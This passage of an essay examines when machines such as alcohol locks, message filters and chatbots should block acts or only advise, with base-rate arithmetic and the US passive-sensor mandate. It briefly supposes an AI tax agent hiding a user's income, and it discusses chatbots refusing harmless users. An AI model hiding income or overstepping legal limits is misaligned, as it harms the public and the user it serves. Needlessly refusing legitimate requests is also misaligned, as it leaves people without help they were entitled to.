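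Responsibility is harder to assign when a filter learns. A woman copies her former partner's threats into a message to a friend and asks to stay the night. The filter takes the message for abuse and silently deletes it, so the friend never replies, and the man finds the woman at home. Neither woman is to blame for the deletion. Matthias's argument suggests that the engineers may not be to blame either, since they couldn't have predicted how the filter would treat this message. But they could have predicted that people would quote threats when asking for help. They also chose to let the filter delete messages without telling the sender, who could otherwise have phoned. The company is responsible for that choice, however unpredictable the filter is.

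The company might reply that an employee approves every deletion. If he has to approve thousands a day, with a second or two for each, he has hardly more control than the Patriot operators had. His approval would do little to protect users, but it would give the company someone to blame.

### When the machine misses the wrong act

A faulty lock could also show green when the woman is drunk, and she could then drive off and hit a cyclist. She would have caused the crash, so her responsibility would depend mainly on what she knew or should have known.

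She has a good excuse if she drank two glasses of punch without knowing the host had made it unusually strong, felt fine, and trusted a lock that had always been accurate. Most of the responsibility then lies with whoever made or maintained the lock. But if she drank a bottle of wine and blew into the tube to see whether she could get away with driving, she has no excuse. The manufacturer is still responsible for the fault, but she is no less responsible for driving when she knew she was drunk.

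The complacent driver falls between these two. Over the years she has stopped counting her drinks, so she doesn't know that she is over the limit. But she could easily have kept count, so her ignorance is partly her own fault. She has a better excuse if the manufacturer advertised the lock as a way to stop worrying about how much she drank. The manufacturer couldn't cancel that message by calling the device only an aid in the manual, and if it relied on that line after a crash, it would be shifting its own share of the blame onto the customer. She still had far more control than the Patriot operators, because she decided how much to drink.

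People who delegate to AI may also expect it to catch their own wrongdoing. Suppose a business owner tells an AI agent to make his tax bill as low as possible, assuming that its safeguards will prevent anything illegal, and the agent hides some of his income. He never ordered fraud, but he knew it was one way to reach the goal, stood to gain from it, and could have read the return before signing it. He can't appeal to a responsibility gap if he avoided knowing what the agent would do. If he had asked only for an accurate return and checked it with reasonable care, he would have a much better excuse, and more of the responsibility would fall on the agent's developers.

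### When feeling less responsible is accurate

People are right to feel less responsible if, through no fault of their own, they had less control or knew less. This seems true of the drone supervisors with one option. They could accept or reject the AI's choice, but the drone would have crashed either way.

But the people with six options couldn't have saved the drone in the last flight either. They felt more responsible, presumably because they had picked an action themselves and didn't know that all the others would fail too. Some philosophers would agree with Frankfurt that people can be responsible even without an alternative, and would say these participants were right to feel responsible for their choice. But if the participants believed a better choice would have saved the drone, they were mistaken. In this case, the higher ratings were probably less accurate than the lower ones, so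 a fall in felt responsibility isn't in itself evidence of moral decline.

Feeling less responsible also doesn't reduce a person's duties. *Owning what one did not make*, a paper about creative work with AI, separates feeling answerable for a work from the duties of a person's role. A publisher may feel that the software wrote the book, but still has to check it before it goes on sale. Similarly, a driver may feel that the lock decides whether she is fit to drive, but still has a duty not to drive drunk.

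People can also be right to feel less responsible and still become less careful as a result. If an alcohol lock almost never fails, drivers are right to think that it prevents most drunk driving. Some may then stop watching how much they drink, which will make them more likely to drive drunk on the rare night when the lock fails. Skitka's flight simulator experiment suggests that drivers would be more careful if they expected to answer for the result. It is fair to make them answer for how much they drink, because they control it. But making them answer for a hidden fault in the sensor would only turn them into moral crumple zones, because they couldn't have found the fault however careful they were.

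## When should a system block and when should it advise?

Engineers and lawmakers have to decide whether each machine should block an act, delay it or only warn against it before psychologists know what ten years with an alcohol lock does to a driver's character. The arguments on both sides suggest six questions that engineers and lawmakers could ask.

| Question | Blocking is easier to defend if | Advising is easier to defend if | Who supplies the argument |
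| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How bad is the harm, and can anyone undo it? | Someone could die | An apology or a refund would repair it | Persson and Savulescu |
| Who suffers it? | People who never agreed to the risk | The person making the choice | Mill, Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist |
| Do people agree on the rule? | Almost everyone accepts it | Many of the people it restricts reject it | Brownsword, Rich, Custers |
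| How often is the machine wrong? | Rarely | Often | Rich |
| Can the person stop and think? | She has no time, or she is drunk | She has time and a clear head | Schelling, Vallor |
| Is she still learning? | She can learn the skill elsewhere | She needs practice in this very decision | Vallor, Ferdman |

Whether there is much of a case for blocking depends on how severe the harm is and who suffers it. If the harm is small, or falls only on the person who chooses it, a block needs some other justification, such as an earlier request from that person to be blocked. The remaining questions mostly affect how strict the system should be and what else it should do.

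The choice between blocking and advising should depend on how easily the system's mistakes can be undone, as well as the person's. A bank should hold a transfer it suspects is fraudulent, because it can release the money the next morning if it is wrong, whereas a pensioner who has sent his savings to a swindler will probably never get them back. But when a filter silently deletes a plea for help, the mistake may be impossible to undo.

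People have to agree on the details that the machine enforces as well as on the general rule. Drivers who all condemn drunk driving may still disagree about whether the blood alcohol limit should be 0.05 or 0.08 grams per decilitre, and an ignition lock has to use one number.

Automatic emergency braking is the easiest case for the question about time. Under an American rule due to take effect in 2029, new cars would have to brake by themselves at up to 90 miles an hour to avoid another vehicle, and at up to 45 to avoid a pedestrian. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that regulators now propose to wait until 2031. A driver has perhaps a second to react, so automatic braking doesn't take any moral deliberation away from her. The woman from the dinner has all evening to consider advice, but she thinks less clearly as the evening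 goes on. Advice would help her most before the first glass, and the lock is there for midnight, when she is less able to use advice.

People with time and a clear head respond to advice, though sometimes only a little. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which Twitter asked some users to reconsider before they posted something offensive. Those users posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets than users who got no prompt. They also wrote fewer such tweets later, so the prompt may have taught them something. A 6 percent reduction may be acceptable for rude tweets, but it would be a poor result for drunk driving.

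The question about learning often points to a different answer from the others. The woman's seventeen-year-old son needs practice in judging when not to drive, but a cyclist shouldn't be hurt while he learns. He can keep the lock and practise on decisions that endanger nobody, such as planning a lift home or refusing one from a drunk friend. Blocking is harder to justify for unkind messages at school, where the harm is usually mild and software easily misclassifies teasing between friends as cruelty. A school could reasonably block threats and only ask the sender a question before other unkind messages are sent.

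### How often would the car be wrong?

Accuracy sounds like a technical detail, but it can decide the matter when the act is rare. In its February 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. That is about one drunk trip in 1,800. Suppose every car had a sensor that was right 99.9 percent of the time, for drunk and sober drivers alike:

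1. It would stop 99.9 percent of the 127 million drunk trips, or about 126.9 million, and miss about 127,000.
2. It would also stop 0.1 percent of the nearly 227 billion sober trips, or about 227 million.
3. It would therefore stop about 354 million trips altogether, and 227 million of those stops, or 64 percent, would be mistakes.

So when the sensor kept a car from starting, the driver would more likely be sober than drunk, even though the sensor was almost always right. Someone who made a thousand trips a year would expect to be wrongly blocked about once.

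NHTSA gives a much lower figure, saying that 99.9 percent accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers missed. Its report doesn't show the calculation, so the reason for the difference is unclear. NHTSA may have been considering a period when only some cars had the sensor. If those cars made a tenth of all trips, there would be about 23 million errors. Or it may have defined accuracy differently. The next table keeps detection of drunk drivers at 99.9 percent and changes only the rate of false alarms.

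| Sober trips wrongly stopped | Mistaken stops a year | Share of all stops that are mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 billion | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 2% |

NHTSA's range fits a false-alarm rate between 10 and 100 times lower than one in 1,000.

The 64 percent figure depends on other assumptions too. The estimate of drunk driving is for 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home, and the estimate of trips comes from a 2022 survey. If there were twice as many drunk trips, 47 percent of stops would be mistaken. The calculation also treats every trip alike, whereas a real sensor would make most of its errors near the legal limit. Some of the drivers it stopped by mistake would be at 0.07, and few people would object to stopping them.

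Whether 227 million false stops are too many depends on how much harm each one does. *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026), by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. That is about 23,000 false stops for each life saved. If each one delayed a sober driver by five minutes, the delays would total about eleven weeks per life saved, which seems well worth it. But if even one false stop in 23,000 led to a death, say because someone couldn't reach a hospital, the technology would cause as many deaths as it prevented.

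A second test would greatly reduce false stops. If its errors were independent of the first test's, only one sober driver in a million would fail both, leaving about 227,000 false stops a year. But a drunk driver would get two chances to pass, so missed drunk trips would double to about 254,000. At roughly one death per 10,000 drunk trips, the increase would lead to about 13 more deaths a year. The errors wouldn't be fully independent, though, because whatever caused the first error, such as a drunk passenger's breath, would often cause a second.

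### The American mandate

In November 2021 Congress gave NHTSA three years to require this kind of technology in new passenger cars. The sensor has to work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean that the people in the car don't have to do anything, so a tube the driver blows into wouldn't qualify. The law lets carmakers measure alcohol, watch for signs of impaired driving, or both. The car must then "prevent or limit" driving, so it could apply a milder restriction than a full block, such as a low top speed.

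NHTSA asked for public comment in January 2024 but missed that November's deadline for issuing a rule. The law allows up to three more years. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate, reports that the agency had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule by 24 October 2026. Carmakers therefore do not yet have to install these sensors, although the law calls for them.

NHTSA says it still intends to write the rule and blames the delay mainly on the technology. It knows of no sensor whose maker claims close to 99.9 percent accuracy. American law also requires a safety standard to be objective enough for a carmaker to know in advance whether a car will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath for compliance tests, but no production cars have passive alcohol sensors to try it on.

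MADD says the technology already exists and would add little to the price of a car, with the breath-based version initially adding $150 to $200. MADD and NHTSA are partly talking about different things. Suppliers have announced sensors and cameras that detect signs of drinking, and one supplier expects its system to be in two Japanese models in 2028. But NHTSA wants a system accurate enough to justify stopping someone's car.

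The agency has also lost many of the people who would write the rule. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agency's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, and that 19 rules Congress had ordered were still pending in December 2024.

Some members of Congress want to abolish the mandate. Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, each proposed a one-sentence repeal in the spring. McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, reports that Representative Scott Perry introduced the No Kill Switches in Cars Act in July, citing privacy and cost. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, rejects the popular claim that the government will be able to turn off any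 car at will. The name "kill switch" is misleading because the law requires a car to respond to its own driver's impairment and does not provide for a remote switch.

By the six questions, the mandate does well on everything except accuracy, which suggests introducing it in stages. Cars could warn drivers while the sensors are still unreliable, limit their speed once the sensors improve, and refuse to start only when false alarms are very rare. Warnings will save fewer lives in the meantime, and they could also mislead drivers about what is safe. In its December 2024 report, NHTSA worried that an alert for distracted drivers might teach them that it is "ok" to look away as long as they look back just before the alert goes off. A warning light that comes on at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 could likewise teach people that driving at 0.07 is fine.

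### What chatbots refuse

Accuracy is a harder problem for chatbot companies. A sensor measures alcohol, but a chatbot has to guess what someone intends from a few lines of text. Suppose one question about poisons in 10,000 comes from someone who means harm, and a chatbot judges intentions correctly 99 percent of the time. If it refused everyone it suspected, about 99 percent of its refusals would go to harmless people, including parents whose child had just swallowed something. This is a good reason to reserve fixed refusals for requests that would be disastrous to grant even once.

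The major companies do roughly this, although they organise it differently. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* briefly compares them. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has top-level rules that neither developers nor users can override, and lower-level ones that they can change. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude combines absolute "hard constraints" with behaviour that businesses and users can adjust. Google lets developers choose how strictly to filter harassment or sexual content but always blocks certain core harms. xAI puts more stress on user control within legal and safety limits.

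OpenAI and Anthropic both set only a narrow group of fixed rules. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, they cover, for example, sexual content involving minors and detailed instructions for making weapons capable of mass killing. The hard constraints in the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 cover those two and a few others, including help with seizing illegitimate power over a society. Anthropic tells Claude not to weigh these constraints against anything else.

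For most other requests, Anthropic asks Claude to use judgment and lists considerations close to the six questions: how likely and severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. OpenAI relies more on a ranking of who may change which instruction. A developer can overrule a default, and a user can adjust what the developer leaves open. Each document also contains some of the other's approach, so they differ in emphasis. Fixed rules are easier for users to predict and argue about. Judgment handles unusual cases better, but it leaves more of the moral decisions to a company's model.

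OpenAI and Anthropic both give weight to users' autonomy. OpenAI says it wants users to have as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. If a request seems to work against the user's own goals, the model should say so, suggest alternatives and then accept the user's decision. Anthropic says that when someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their right to choose. Mill drew the same distinction between harm to others and harm to oneself. Anthropic also discusses reliance, which bears on deskilling. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who just wants the code, but should act differently if that person has said they want to learn.

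These documents set out what the companies intend. A model may still refuse too much, or help when it shouldn't.

A refusal only withholds help, so it leaves the user with more choice than a locked car leaves the driver. A man who can't get a chatbot to write a cruel message about a colleague can still write it himself, but he has to find the words, which makes it harder to pretend that the machine did it. Because he can still write the message, the refusal does little to protect the colleague. Refusals protect people much better when the wrongdoer needs expert help, as with biological weapons.

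### Stated reasons

A system that blocks something can at least tell the person why. A pupil who learns which sentence triggered his school's filter can disagree with the decision. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts. After moderators removed someone's post, that person was less likely to have later posts removed if they had received an explanation, and explanations from bots worked about as well as those from humans. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so moderators may have given them more often to people who seemed willing to learn. Fewer removals could also mean that people had learned the rules without caring about the reasons for them.

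Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should tell users when it declines a request so they can look for help elsewhere, but it doesn't always have to give a reason. Withholding the reason can be safer. If a filter shows which word it caught, an abuser can misspell that word next time, and if a chatbot explains exactly which step makes a recipe dangerous, it reveals part of the recipe. Usually, though, the system can state the rule without revealing what triggered it.

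### Overrides and appeals

Judging by the drone experiment, people seem to need a real choice to feel responsible, and an override restores that choice. Accountability is supposed to stop them from abusing the override. The woman whose father is having a heart attack could press an emergency button and drive, knowing she would have to explain herself the next day.

In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (2010), Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 hospital clinicians to usual practice or to software that nearly blocked them from prescribing a blood thinner together with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Clinicians gave up the order 57 percent of the time with the near-block, compared with 14 percent without it. But the researchers ended the trial early because the near-block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.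 Milder alerts are less likely to delay treatment but easier to ignore. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

For cars, the number of deaths an override would allow depends on how many drunk drivers would use it. If they used it on 1 percent of the 127 million drunk trips, about 127 people a year would die, again assuming one death per 10,000 trips. Accountability also requires someone to read the drivers' explanations. If the sensor wrongly stopped one in 1,000 sober trips and a tenth of those drivers used the override, officials would have about 23 million cases a year to review, and they would soon approve them all without scrutiny. An accountable override is therefore practical only if the sensor is very accurate or the driver has to fail a second test before using it.

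Appeals carry less risk because the block can stay in place until someone has decided, but that also makes them useless in an emergency. They suit a suspended account or a deleted post, where a day's delay does little damage and a successful appeal can lead the company to correct its rule. They may not make people feel better treated, though. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal against social media moderation in a large online experiment, and none made people see the decision as fairer or feel more in control than having no appeal. Many participants used the appeal to attack automated moderation as a whole, and their complaints would be useful to anyone deciding whether such a system should exist.

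### Support that fades

A machine can also give less help as its user learns. Teachers have long worked this way, and some experiments support it. In *From Example Study to Problem Solving* (2002), Renkl and colleagues first gave learners complete solutions, then left out one step after another until the learners solved problems alone. These learners did better on similar new problems than learners who alternated between complete examples and whole problems. The benefit was less clear for problems of a different kind, so moral skill gained in practice exercises may not transfer to everyday life.

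Many American states have graduated licences, which keep new teenage drivers from driving late at night or with several friends, and lift these restrictions as they gain experience. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, compared states with strict programmes to states with none. The rate of fatal crashes was 26 percent lower among 16-year-olds but 12 percent higher among 18-year-olds. The older teenagers may have missed practice they needed, as Vallor would predict. Or more of them may have been beginners, having waited to start driving until 18, when the restrictions no longer applied.

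This finding counts against removing a block all at once when a pupil reaches a set age. A school filter could instead block fewer kinds of message each year and ask more questions, going back a step for a pupil who started bullying someone. His mistakes would hurt his classmates, which is tolerable when the harm is an unkind remark. Nobody should gradually loosen an alcohol lock just to give drivers practice, because each failure could kill someone.

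### Moral exercises

People can also practise moral judgment while every block stays in place. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried out group exercises for people who build, study or use AI. They took the idea partly from early monastic communities, which made decisions together by listening closely to one another. A session runs roughly as follows:

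1. Participants read about a particular AI system, such as an assistant that answers employees' questions.
2. Each writes down the risks alone, then chooses the most serious one and a recommendation for dealing with it.
3. They sit in a circle and read their choices aloud. Nobody comments, and everyone else takes notes.
4. Each picks a recommendation from somebody else that seems especially important.
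5. In the full version, small groups then discuss the recommendations and rank them.

Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots in 2024. Thirteen employees of a digital services company in Milan took part in a four-hour session about a tool the company was developing. Twenty people at a research workshop and 15 university students did 90-minute versions without the final discussion.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the employees rated the exercise on a five-point scale, with averages of 4.2 for how far it had stimulated ethical reflection and 4.8 for usefulness. All of them fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. The company used the results in its further work on the tool. The researchers at the workshop seemed less involved. They tended to write stock phrases such as "human in the loop", perhaps because their case was fictional and nothing in their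 own lives depended on it.

Crafa and Scantamburlo conclude that the exercises enhanced participants' moral reasoning, but the pilots can't establish this because they had no comparison group and didn't test anyone's judgment before or after. People can enjoy a workshop without reasoning any better afterward. Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge that the effect on participants was hard to measure. They also ran the sessions themselves, and some of those 13 employees worked alongside their own managers, so the employees may have given polite feedback.

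The exercises take time but, unlike overrides and fading support, they don't make victims less safe. They also suit the engineers, officials and moderators who decide what to block, since these people most need to keep their judgment when machines do the blocking. A committee that sets the threshold for an alcohol lock could spend a morning on the case of the daughter whose car wouldn't start. Drivers are less likely to attend, and a classroom exercise wouldn't reproduce the difficulty of deciding whether to drive at midnight, when a driver is tired, slightly drunk and wants to go home.
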